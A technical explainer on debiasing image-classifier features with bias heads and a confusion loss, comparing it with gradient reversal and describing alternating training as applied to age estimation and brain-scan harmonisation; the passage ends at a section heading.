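# Removing known biases from neural network features with bias heads and a confusion loss

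## The problem of spurious bias and the idea of making features blind to it

Neural networks learn to classify images by finding regularities in labelled examples. Some of those regularities are accidents of how the examples were collected, and a network that relies on them makes systematic mistakes on images collected differently. One remedy adds extra output layers, called bias heads, that learn to predict an unwanted cue, such as gender, from the network's internal description of an image. A training objective called the confusion loss then changes that description until the bias heads predict the cue no better than chance.

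*Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) gives an example of spurious bias from photographs of film actors. The pictures came from the IMDb profiles of the 100,000 most popular actors, and about 60,000 remained after the researchers removed images with doubtful labels. The women in these pictures are mostly younger than the men. The researchers trained a network to estimate age using only age labels, then tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in every age category. The network tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's.

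A network trained to estimate age from photos of people in the film business learns to use gender as evidence, although the task doesn't call for it. The women in those photos tend to be younger than the men. If a face could be 35 or 45, guessing 35 for a woman and 45 for a man will be right more often than the reverse, so training reinforces those guesses. Relying on gender in this way produces errors on people outside the film business.

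### How a network turns a face into an age

The network in this experiment has eight layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. The first seven layers, the *backbone*, turn the pixels into a list of 4,096 numbers, called features. This list is the *embedding*. The eighth layer, the *main head*, uses only the embedding to compute a score for each possible answer. The possible answers here are age bins, which Alvi and colleagues made five years wide, with wider bins at the two ends.

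The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Cross-entropy then measures how far these probabilities are from a target. For a labelled photograph, the target assigns a probability of one to the correct bin, and the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigned to that bin. The loss is about 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The target can also be another distribution, such as the uniform one used in the confusion loss, which gives every answer the same probability.

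Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The calculation runs backwards from the head through the backbone, so reducing errors at the output also changes the features. An engineer can hold some weights fixed while training others, and can attach several heads to one backbone.

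Nothing in the average loss refers to gender. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training will favour an irrelevant attribute over the relevant one if the irrelevant attribute is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, illustrate this with handwritten digits, each class of which has its own colour in the training set. A rule based on colour fits those data as perfectly as one based on shape, and colour is easier to extract. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), networks also tend to rely on the irrelevant cue when the relevant features are noisier. This probably applies to the film actors, because age is hard to read from a photograph, whereas a gender classifier that Alvi and colleagues trained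 on the cleaned pictures was right 99% of the time.

### Irrelevant information and reliance on it

A *spurious variation* is a property of the input that is irrelevant to the task, such as the direction a person is facing when the task is to judge their age. A *spurious bias* is a model's reliance on such a property, which the model learns because the property happens to correlate with the label in the training data. The *skew* of a dataset is the strength of this correlation.

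An embedding can contain spurious information that doesn't bias the network's predictions. Alvi and colleagues trained new classifiers on the embeddings of an ordinary age network. The classifiers identified which of five directions a face was turned in 66% of the time (chance is 20%) and which of four broad ancestral origins the person had 83% of the time (chance is 25%). These results don't show that the age estimates depended on pose or ancestry. Some of the information may not come from training on age, since the backbone began as a face recognition network and the researchers left its five lowest layers unchanged.

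Skin cancer diagnosis includes an example of each kind. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) treat the ink marks and rulers in dermatologists' pictures as a source of bias, because earlier tests on the same lesions with and without ink had shown that the marks made a classifier perform worse. They treat the make of the imaging instrument as spurious variation, because it differs from clinic to clinic and they wanted a classifier that would work with instruments absent from its training data.

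An experiment in *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) gives a good reason to remove spurious information from features even when the main head may not be using it. The task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, among which blond men are rare. Training to minimise the loss of the worst-served group, instead of the average loss, raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.3%. Yet a *probe*, a new classifier trained afterwards on frozen embeddings, could still recover gender 92.5% of the time. The researchers then kept the backbone frozen and trained a new main head on the ordinary skewed data. Its accuracy in the worst group was 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% from training the whole network in the ordinary way. Deng and colleagues note that these figures do not settle whether the original head used gender. The figures do suggest that spurious variation left in the features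 can make a new head biased.

If the embedding carries no trace of gender, the main head cannot use gender to estimate age, because the embedding is its only input. This requires *invariant features*, whose distribution is the same for every value of the spurious variation. If the embeddings of men and women have the same distribution, so do the age estimates that any head computes from them. Kim and colleagues argue similarly that if the backbone extracts no information about the biased cue, the training data are effectively unbiased for the head.

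Removing only part of a bias from the features still gives a partial guarantee about decisions based on them. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) considered yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people and proved an upper bound on the gap between the groups' rates of "yes". The bound depends on how well the best possible classifier could tell the two groups' features apart. In practice, we only have a trained classifier, which may be worse at this than the best possible one.

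Invariance is also a stricter requirement than an unbiased prediction. A main head can ignore gender by giving no weight to the features that reveal it, but an invariant embedding cannot contain those features, so it also loses any information they carried about age.

### The design in outline

Alvi and colleagues keep the backbone and the main head and add a bias head for each spurious variation. Each bias head classifies the same embedding as the main head, but into the classes of its spurious variation, such as "woman" and "man".

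The bias head and the backbone are trained towards opposing goals. The *bias classification loss*, an ordinary cross-entropy against the true labels, trains the bias head to recognise gender from the current features as accurately as possible. The confusion loss then trains the backbone, with the bias head held fixed, to push the head's output towards equal probabilities for every answer. The main head's loss keeps the features useful for judging age. Without this loss, the backbone could satisfy the confusion loss by producing the same embedding for every photograph.

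Each change to the backbone leaves the bias head out of date, so it must be retrained to detect whatever traces of gender remain. Training therefore alternates between updating the backbone and retraining the head. The goal is an embedding from which even a newly trained bias head can predict gender no better than chance.

### From naming datasets to removing named biases

The idea of using a classifier to expose bias goes back to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the visual world, this should have been close to impossible, but the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The differences between collections also affected object recognition. Systems for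 recognising cars scored 53.4% on average precision when tested on images from the collection they were trained on, and 27.5% when tested on images from another.

Larger collections have not made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to sort images from three web collections, and it named the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of this success came from faint traces that resizing leaves in an image, which depend on its original resolution. When they fed such networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned roughly three quarters or more of them to the collection in which that size is common. Grouping the real images by content alone matched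 the collections only 47% of the time. A classifier that can tell two sets of images apart therefore shows that the sets differ, but the difference may be one that nobody had in mind.

Researchers in domain adaptation turned the game into a training method. They wanted a network trained in one setting, the source domain, to work in another, the target domain. For example, a household robot might learn to recognize objects from standard photographs and then have to find them in somebody's kitchen. If the features of the two domains were indistinguishable, a head trained on the source should also work on the target.

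*Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) tries to make features blind to an image's domain without using a domain classifier. It adds to the training loss a penalty on the distance between the average embedding of the source images and that of the target images. With product photographs from Amazon as the source and unlabelled webcam pictures as the target, the method reached 59.4% accuracy on the webcam pictures, compared with 52.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Its weakness is that two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still be quite different.

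*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), developed at the same time, replaces the distance with a classifier that learns to tell source from target. A special layer multiplies the classifier's gradient by a negative number before it reaches the backbone, so the backbone's updates make the domains harder to tell apart instead of easier. This method, called *gradient reversal*, is still the main alternative to the confusion loss.

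A year later, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) introduced the confusion loss in its present form in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*. They also used a domain classifier, but trained the backbone to bring the classifier's output close to a uniform distribution. Alvi and colleagues prefer this to gradient reversal because reversal penalises the classifier's correct answers, while the uniform target aims to make the classifier equally uninformative about every class. With two classes, for example, a gender classifier that is always wrong still reveals gender, because flipping its answers gives the correct ones.

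All this work aimed to make whole datasets alike. The approach extends easily to a named property such as gender, because one can treat men and women as two domains, and others did so before Alvi and colleagues. Edwards and Storkey noted the parallel in 2015, when they trained features against an adversary that tried to recover gender from census records or race from hospital records. A few months before *Turning a Blind Eye*, Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Right for the Right Reason*, used gradient reversal to make an image classifier "agnostic" to a protected concept. Alvi and colleagues contributed by applying the confusion loss to named biases instead of domains, and by removing several biases at once from one backbone.

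### What has to be known beforehand

The method requires the engineer to know what the bias is and to have labels for it. Kim and colleagues state the same condition for their own technique. They point out that this is the reverse of domain adaptation, because the engineer has no images from the setting where the network will be used but does know what is wrong with the training data.

In the method of Alvi and colleagues, the labels for each spurious variation can come from a separate dataset from the main task's, which matters because few datasets record age, gender, ancestry and pose together. They took age and gender labels from the actors' profiles and pose labels from an existing face dataset, and they assembled 14,000 pictures of their own for ancestral origin. They chose its four categories (sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian subcontinent, Europe and East Asia) because they are visually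 distinct. A bias head learns only the distinctions in its labels, so the method did not aim to remove finer differences within those four groups.

Someone must also decide which properties are spurious, because this cannot be determined from the data alone. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine learning researchers use the word and found that very few rely on that definition. Researchers object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not what a human would use, or causes social harm. A cue can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. The link between gender and age among film actors is a product of the film business and fails outside it. Waterbirds, however, really do appear against water more often than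 landbirds do, so a classifier that relies on the background will often be right on new photographs too. The background is spurious in this case only because the classifier is meant to recognize birds rather than habitats.

Removing known biases leaves in place any that nobody has thought of. Some current work tries to do without bias labels. For instance, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen, derives candidate biases from several different representations of the same images, and tests each candidate in the features of the model being corrected. Results in this setting remain uneven. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares methods on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label. Most debiasing methods did worse on the worst-served group than a plain linear classifier on the same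 frozen features without debiasing.

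## How the confusion loss works

Training uses three losses, all of them cross-entropies. They differ in their targets and in the weights they may change. For one photograph in the age example, let $r_j$ be the probability that the main head gives to age bin $j$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the bias head gives to class $k$ of the spurious variation. There are $K$ such classes, so $K=2$ for "woman" and "man". If the correct age bin is $y$ and the true bias class is $b$, the main loss, the bias classification loss and the confusion loss are

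$$L_{\text{main}}=-\log r_y,\qquad L_{\text{bias}}=-\log p_b,\qquad L_{\text{conf}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k .$$

The logarithms are natural, and training averages each loss over many photographs.

| Loss | Changes the main head | Changes the bias head | Changes the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss | yes | no | yes |
| Bias classification loss | no | yes | no |
| Confusion loss | no | no | yes |

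The bias classification loss updates only the bias head, and the confusion loss updates only the backbone. If the classification loss also updated the backbone, training would make gender easier to read from the features. If the confusion loss also updated the bias head, the head could reach a uniform output by setting its own weights to zero, without changing the features. In 2015, Tzeng and colleagues set the learning rates to separate the updates in the same way.

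The backbone minimises $L_{\text{main}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the confusion loss. Alvi and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$, while the 2015 work on domains used 0.01.

### What the loss measures

A little algebra splits the confusion loss into a constant and a distance:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\log K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}=\log K+\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p).$$

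Here $U$ is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The confusion loss has a minimum of $\log K$, which it reaches only when the head gives every class the same probability. Alvi and colleagues computed a KL divergence in their code instead of the cross-entropy. In the direction written here, the two differ only by $\log K$, which doesn't depend on any weight, so they have the same gradient.

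With two classes, the minimum loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A head that outputs (0.99, 0.01) gives a loss of $-\tfrac12(\log 0.99+\log 0.01)$, about 2.31, and the loss is the same if the head is equally sure of the other class. An output of (0.6, 0.4) gives about 0.71, only 3% above the minimum. Yet if women's photographs all produced (0.6, 0.4) and men's all produced (0.4, 0.6), the head would identify every person's gender correctly. Because the loss is very flat near its minimum, a value close to $\log K$ is poor evidence that the cue has been removed.

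The minimum also depends on the number of classes. *ImUnity* (Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues, 2021) applied the confusion loss to brain scans from 11 imaging sites, so the minimum, $\log K$, is about 2.40. A confusion loss of 2.3 would be impossible there, but in the gender example it would mean the head is almost certain.

The bias classification loss uses the true bias class $b$, but the confusion loss does not. Once the bias head has learned from labelled photographs, the backbone can learn from any photograph the head can process. Roy and Boddeti (2019), who also train features towards a uniform output in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, see two uses for this: photographs without gender labels can still help shape the features, and an organisation can keep sensitive labels away from the part of the system that trains the backbone.

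### When a uniform output implies invariant features

A bias head might output (0.5, 0.5) because the features contain no information about gender, or because the head is bad at detecting it. The mathematical justification for the confusion loss excludes the second possibility by assuming an ideal head, one with the lowest possible bias classification loss on the current features.

Suppose 70% of the photographs with a particular embedding $f$ show women. If the head assigns probability $q$ to "woman" for that embedding, its average loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q=0.3/(1-q)$, so $q=0.7$. Roy and Boddeti prove more generally that, for any fixed backbone, the ideal head outputs the true probability of each bias class given the embedding, $P(b\mid f)$.

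Putting that output into the confusion loss and averaging over all embeddings gives

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[L_{\text{conf}}\big]=\log K+\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,P(b\mid f)\big)\big].$$

The second term is never negative. It is zero only if $P(b\mid f)=1/K$ for essentially every embedding that occurs. If the bias classes are equally common, so that $P(b)=1/K$ as well, Bayes' rule then gives

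$$P(f\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(b)}=\frac{(1/K)\,P(f)}{1/K}=P(f).$$

The embeddings have the same distribution for women as for men, so the features are invariant. Conversely, if the features are independent of gender, then $P(b\mid f)=P(b)=1/K$ and the loss is at its minimum. With an ideal head and balanced classes, the confusion loss is therefore lowest exactly when the features are invariant.

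This result identifies the minimum but does not guarantee that training reaches it. Each backbone update lowers the loss only for the current head, and a retrained head may predict gender as accurately as before. A real head may also be far from ideal. The head in Alvi and colleagues' network is a single layer, which can separate classes only with flat boundaries in embedding space.

### Gradients, and the comparison with gradient reversal

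Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal trains the bias head in the same way, but multiplies the head's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the backbone, where $\lambda$ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The head therefore lowers the bias classification loss while the backbone raises it.

Both techniques act on the backbone through the head's raw scores, the numbers $z_k$ that softmax turns into probabilities. Since $\log p_j=z_j-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, raising the score $z_k$ changes $\log p_j$ at the rate $\mathbb{1}[j=k]-p_k$, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The gradients that start the backward pass are then

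$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\frac{1}{K},\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial(-L_{\text{bias}})}{\partial z_k}=-\big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=b]\big),$$

with $\lambda$ set to one in the second. The table gives both for the score of the true class when there are two classes. It also includes an alternative that trains the backbone on the ordinary classification loss with the two labels swapped. A positive number means that training lowers the true class's score, and a negative number means that training raises it.

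| Probability the head gives the true class | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The first row shows a problem with gradient reversal at the start of training. Gender is easy to read from the features, so the head soon becomes almost certain, and the backbone receives a gradient of only 0.01 when there is the most gender information to remove. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng et al., 2017) describes this vanishing gradient and notes that swapped labels avoid it. The confusion loss also avoids it, with a gradient of 0.49. It's less clear how much this matters in practice, since Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels for the same reason and saw no significant improvement.

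The last row gives a stronger reason to use the confusion loss. When the head is confidently wrong, its output still reveals gender, but reversal keeps lowering the true class's score, with a gradient of 0.99. The confusion loss raises that score back towards one half. Swapped labels have a similar defect because their target is also a confident wrong answer. Tzeng and colleagues wrote in 2017 that swapped labels lead to oscillation when the features of both domains are changing, because the classifier can flip its predictions once the features have reached their target.

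If the head is a single layer with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ for its two classes, the gradient of the confusion loss with respect to the embedding is $(p_1-\tfrac12)(w_1-w_2)$. Each step moves the embedding along the one direction that the head uses to tell women from men, towards the boundary from either side. Gradient reversal moves each embedding towards the other gender's side and continues after it has crossed the boundary. Neither technique acts directly on traces of gender in other directions, which is one reason for retraining the head afterwards.

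With more than two classes, reversal also can't distinguish some outputs that differ in how informative they are. Roy and Boddeti compare two outputs over three classes, (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), when the first class is correct. The bias classification loss is the same for both because it depends only on the 0.33 given to the correct class. The first output is more informative, because it favours the third class over the second. The confusion loss is lower for the uniform output, at about 1.11 compared with 1.19 for the first.

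The reversed loss also has no lower limit, because $-L_{\text{bias}}$ goes to negative infinity as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) tried to hide people's identities, starting with an objective similar to Ganin and Lempitsky's. They found that training was unstable and gave a poor balance between anonymity and accuracy. They argue that there is never a reason to make the head worse than random guessing. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) similarly objects that flipped gradients do not guarantee invariance and, in the worst case, lead to the opposite optimum.

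These objections apply when the head is imperfect or lags behind the backbone. With an ideal head, reversal has a sound objective, because the head's average bias classification loss equals the uncertainty about gender that remains once the embedding is known. That uncertainty is greatest when gender and the embedding are independent. In theory, reversal even has an advantage over the confusion loss. The head and the backbone work on the same quantity with opposite signs, so a small enough backbone step against an ideal head reduces what a retrained head can learn about gender from the features. The confusion loss does not guarantee this, because the head and the backbone minimise different losses.

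Roy and Boddeti compared the two approaches in a tiny network whose backbone, main head and bias head have one weight each, all updated at the same time. In place of the confusion loss, they trained the backbone to maximise the entropy of the bias head's output, which has the same uniform target. With the main head's weight held at zero, the other two weights converged to the solution under the entropy loss, but moved around it without reaching it under the reversed loss. With a different form of bias head, the weights converged under both losses, so the example shows that reversal can fail to converge but not that it usually does.

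Reversal is simpler to run because it updates the head and the backbone in a single backward pass. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the confusion loss took longer because it needs a second pass, and that reversal was generally more effective for its agents. But in Roy and Boddeti's tests on images, the uniform target generally left less information about the bias for a new classifier to find.

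Reversal is still common. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses it to make a language model's features independent of demographic group, and describes it as convenient because it needs no alternating steps. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it with a three-layer head that predicts gender from the features of a network that outlines objects in images.

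### Unequal bias classes

The argument for invariance assumed that the bias classes were equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of the photographs show men and that the features carry no information about gender. The head then does best by outputting the class frequencies, (0.9, 0.1), for every photograph, which gives a confusion loss of $-\tfrac12(\log 0.9+\log 0.1)$, or about 1.20. The loss stays there however long training continues, so comparing it with the minimum of 0.69 would wrongly suggest that the features still reveal gender.

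Against an ideal head, invariant features still give the lowest possible loss. An ideal head's average output over the dataset always equals the class frequencies. Because the KL divergence is convex, any variation around that average raises the loss, so features that reveal gender would have a loss above 1.20.

The practical problem is that the gradient doesn't vanish at the solution. For every photograph, the gradient on the score for "man" is $0.9-0.5=0.4$, so unless the head's weights are exactly zero, the backbone is always pushed to move the embedding towards the "woman" side. Moving all embeddings by the same amount removes no information, and the head can cancel the shift by adjusting a constant in its scores. The same push then repeats, and the features used by the main head keep changing for no benefit.

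Gradient reversal avoids this problem. When the head outputs the class frequencies for every photograph, the reversed gradients on its scores average to zero over the dataset, because the contributions from the many men and the few women cancel.

Roy and Boddeti state that the best backbone makes the bias head's output uniform whenever the task label and the sensitive property are independent. They do not mention class frequencies, and their proof holds the head fixed while the features change. If the head is then retrained, its average output must match the class frequencies again, so its output stays uniform only if the classes are balanced.

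Alvi and colleagues deal with imbalance by weighting each example's loss by the inverse of its class's relative frequency. In the 90/10 dataset, a photograph of a woman then counts nine times as much as a photograph of a man. The two groups contribute equally to the bias classification loss, and a head that sees only noise does best by answering (0.5, 0.5). With real features, the ideal weighted head outputs

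$$p_k=\frac{P(f\mid k)}{\sum_{j}P(f\mid j)},$$

which is uniform for every embedding exactly when all the classes have the same distribution of features. The weighting thus restores the link between a minimal confusion loss and invariance. Its weakness is that the head's picture of the rare class rests on few photographs, each with a large weight, so a handful of wrong labels can mislead it. For head pose, Alvi and colleagues avoided the issue by selecting a training set of 24,000 images with equal numbers in each class.

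Another solution is to use the class frequencies as the target, so that the backbone minimises the cross-entropy between them and the head's output. The gradient on each score is then $p_k$ minus the frequency of class $k$, which is zero for the head that sees only noise. Feutry and colleagues get a similar result by computing the head's cross-entropy twice, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn independently of the images in the same proportions, and training the backbone to shrink the absolute difference. A head that always outputs (0.9, 0.1) has a cross-entropy of about 0.33 both times, so the penalty is zero. The absolute value also removes the reward for confident errors, because a head that does worse than random guessing incurs a penalty too.

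When the property to hide has many classes, such as a person's identity, a head may find most of them easy to rule out and only a few hard to tell apart. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) replace the uniform target with one that gives a larger share to the classes most similar to the input. This concentrates the training on confusing each face with those that resemble it. On the CIFAR-100 image collection, a new classifier recovered the hidden class 16% of the time with either this target or Roy and Boddeti's uniform one, but accuracy on the main task was 82% with this target and 71% with the uniform one. The figures for the uniform target came from earlier publications, so other changes in the system may explain some of the difference.

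### Learning Not to Learn and the hybrid

The best-known relative of this method that uses gradient reversal is *Learning Not to Learn*. Kim and colleagues begin with the mutual information between the bias and the features, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(b;f)=H(b)-H(b\mid f).$$

$H(b)$ is the entropy of the bias, or the uncertainty about a person's gender before seeing the embedding, and $H(b\mid f)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The mutual information $I(b;f)$ is zero exactly when the features are independent of the bias, whether or not the classes are balanced. The aim is to minimise the main loss plus $\lambda I(b;f)$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the mutual information term. $H(b)$ depends only on the data, so the backbone can reduce $I(b;f)$ only by increasing $H(b\mid f)$.

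Calculating $H(b\mid f)$ requires the true probabilities $P(b\mid f)$, which are unknown. Kim and colleagues replace them with the bias head's output, on condition that the two are equal. Since no real head meets that condition exactly, they relax it to a penalty on the divergence between them, and in practice they train the head with the ordinary bias classification loss. They then add gradient reversal, on the reasoning that the backbone should also make the head's job harder. The head minimises $L_{\text{bias}}$, and the backbone minimises

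$$L_{\text{main}}+\lambda\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k-\mu L_{\text{bias}},$$

where $\mu$ is the weight of the reversed loss. The middle term is the negative entropy of the head's output. Like the confusion loss, it is lowest when the output is uniform, and it doesn't use the true bias label.

The entropy term and the confusion loss nevertheless behave differently away from the minimum. The entropy term equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)-\log K$, while the confusion loss uses the KL divergence with $p$ and $U$ in the opposite order. The gradient of the entropy term on the score $z_k$ is $p_k(\log p_k+H(p))$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the output. When the head gives the true class a probability of 0.99, this gradient is about 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the confusion loss. The entropy term therefore has little effect when the head is nearly certain, much like reversal.

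The entropy term also does little to prevent the head from being confidently wrong. When the head gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the entropy term raises that class's score with a gradient of about 0.05, while gradient reversal lowers it with a gradient of 0.99. At that point, the entropy term would need roughly 22 times the weight of gradient reversal to balance it.

A hybrid keeps gradient reversal but replaces the entropy term with the confusion loss, so the backbone minimises $L_{\text{main}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}-\mu L_{\text{bias}}$. Kim and colleagues tested this combination, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later used it for skin lesions under the name CLGR, for "confusion loss" and "gradient reversal". Unlike the confusion loss, the reversed term requires a bias label for every image it uses.

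With two classes and a probability $p$ for the true class, the hybrid's gradient on that class's score is $\alpha(p-\tfrac12)+\mu(1-p)$. If $\alpha$ is at most twice $\mu$, this is positive for every $p$ between zero and one, so training the backbone against a fixed head keeps pushing the head's predictions towards confident error. If $\alpha$ is larger, the two parts balance at a value of $p$ below one half, such as one third when $\alpha=4\mu$. In practice the head is retrained too, and it would use any such reversal of the classes to predict the true class, so these figures don't show that the hybrid is worse than the confusion loss alone. When Kim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats despite a misleading link with fur colour, the hybrid was more accurate than either of its components alone.

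## Training in alternating steps

A single training step cannot minimise both the bias classification loss and the confusion loss. Suppose one optimiser tried to lower $L_{\text{bias}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}$ by changing the bias head and the backbone together. Collecting the terms gives

$$L_{\text{bias}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}=-(1+\alpha)\sum_{k}t_k\log p_k,\qquad t_b=\frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha},\qquad t_k=\frac{\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}\ \text{ for } k\neq b.$$

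This is an ordinary cross-entropy with a slightly softened target label. With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target probability for the true class is about 95%, so the network would learn to recognise gender and predict it with that confidence. Setting $\alpha=1$ lowers the target to 75%, and no finite $\alpha$ lowers it to 50%.

The losses therefore have to change different weights, in alternating steps. In 2015, Tzeng and colleagues alternated between one update of the bias head and one of the backbone, holding the other fixed each time. The bias head's update comes first, because an out-of-date head gives the backbone a poor signal about what to remove.

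### The 2018 algorithm

Alvi and colleagues call their procedure Joint Learning and Unlearning. Each pass through its outer loop has two parts:

1. Hold the backbone fixed and minimise the bias classification loss over the weights of the bias heads. Continue until the gradient is zero, when no small change to the heads would improve them.
2. Hold the bias heads fixed and update the backbone and the main head to lower $L_{\text{main}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}$.

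The loop then starts again with the changed features.

Part 1 is meant to supply the ideal head that the theory assumes. For a single-layer head on fixed features, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the head's weights, so training finds the best head of that kind instead of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. A head with more layers might still do better. In practice, the gradient doesn't reach exactly zero. If a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss a little further, so training needs a stopping rule, such as ending when the loss has almost stopped falling.

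The network was VGG-M, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Alvi and colleagues froze the convolutional layers because updating them brought no significant improvement and freezing them made training much faster. This left only the last two of the backbone's seven layers to train, so the confusion loss removed gender only from the output of those two layers.

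They trained by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001, and used a rate ten times higher for the main head and the bias heads. The higher rate suits the bias heads because they have to adjust after every change to the backbone. The confusion loss had a weight of $\alpha=0.1$, and each bias head's classification loss had a weight of one.

### Pretraining and the three-stage version

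Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, adapted the method to brain scans, treating the scanner as the spurious variation. They first train the backbone and main head on the main loss, and the bias head on the bias classification loss, until the main task converges. After that, every batch of scans goes through three updates:

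1. The main loss updates the backbone and the main head.
2. The bias classification loss updates the bias head.
3. The confusion loss updates the backbone.

The bias head's update always comes immediately before the confusion update, so that the head has just adjusted to the current features. The 2018 algorithm retrains the head to convergence each time, while this version relies on pretraining to give the head a good start and on frequent small updates to keep it current. The time per batch rose from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds, which is less than triple because the second and third updates each change only some of the weights. Predictions from the finished network take no longer than before.

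Pretraining also makes the head's later failure informative. If the head never learned to recognise scanners and gives each one the same probability, the confusion loss leaves the backbone unchanged. The head's accuracy then stays at chance, as it would after a successful removal, even if the features still identify every scanner. A head that is too simple, or that has wrong labels to learn from, can produce the same result. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore require the head to predict the scanner accurately before unlearning starts. That accuracy is worth recording, because chance accuracy after unlearning is evidence of removal only if the head was accurate beforehand, for example at 98%.

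In *HarmonyTM*, Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pretrain in two stages. They train the backbone and a head for diagnosing Parkinson's disease to convergence, then freeze the backbone and train the scanner head to convergence. They start the three updates per batch after both stages are complete. *Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details* applies the unlearning step to image generation. It uses a similar adversarial loss to remove scanner traces from the features that guide a diffusion model, which then generates the scan in the style of a chosen scanner.

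### Which layer the bias head reads

If the features at one layer of a simple chain of layers were perfectly invariant to the scanner, no later layer could identify it. In practice, removal is rarely perfect, and later layers can learn to use the remaining traces if that lowers the main loss. For predicting age from brain scans, Dinsdale and colleagues attached the bias head to the first fully connected layer, which has a compact output and few weights after it.

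The choice is harder in a U-Net, a common network for segmentation (assigning a label such as "grey matter" to every point in an image). Its encoder shrinks the image in stages to a small *bottleneck*, and its decoder expands the result back to full size. Skip connections also copy features from each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same resolution. These connections carry scanner information around the bottleneck, which otherwise seems a natural place for a bias head because it holds the most compressed features.

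Dinsdale and colleagues compared three positions using scans from UK Biobank and OASIS. The Dice score in the table measures the overlap between the predicted and reference tissue regions, from zero for no overlap to one for a perfect match. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicts the scanner from the output of the final convolutional layer. Chance accuracy is 50%.

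| Position of the bias head | Dice score, UK Biobank | Dice score, OASIS | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final convolutional layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Bottleneck | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

A head at the bottleneck made segmentation worse and training much less stable, and it left the scanner fully recognisable at the end of the network. Dinsdale and colleagues suspect that the head constrained the compressed features too tightly for the network to represent the brain well. The comparison somewhat favours the final layer, because the separate classifier takes its input from the same layer as a head placed there. But scanner information matters most in that layer, because the network computes its segmentation from it.

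### What goes into each batch

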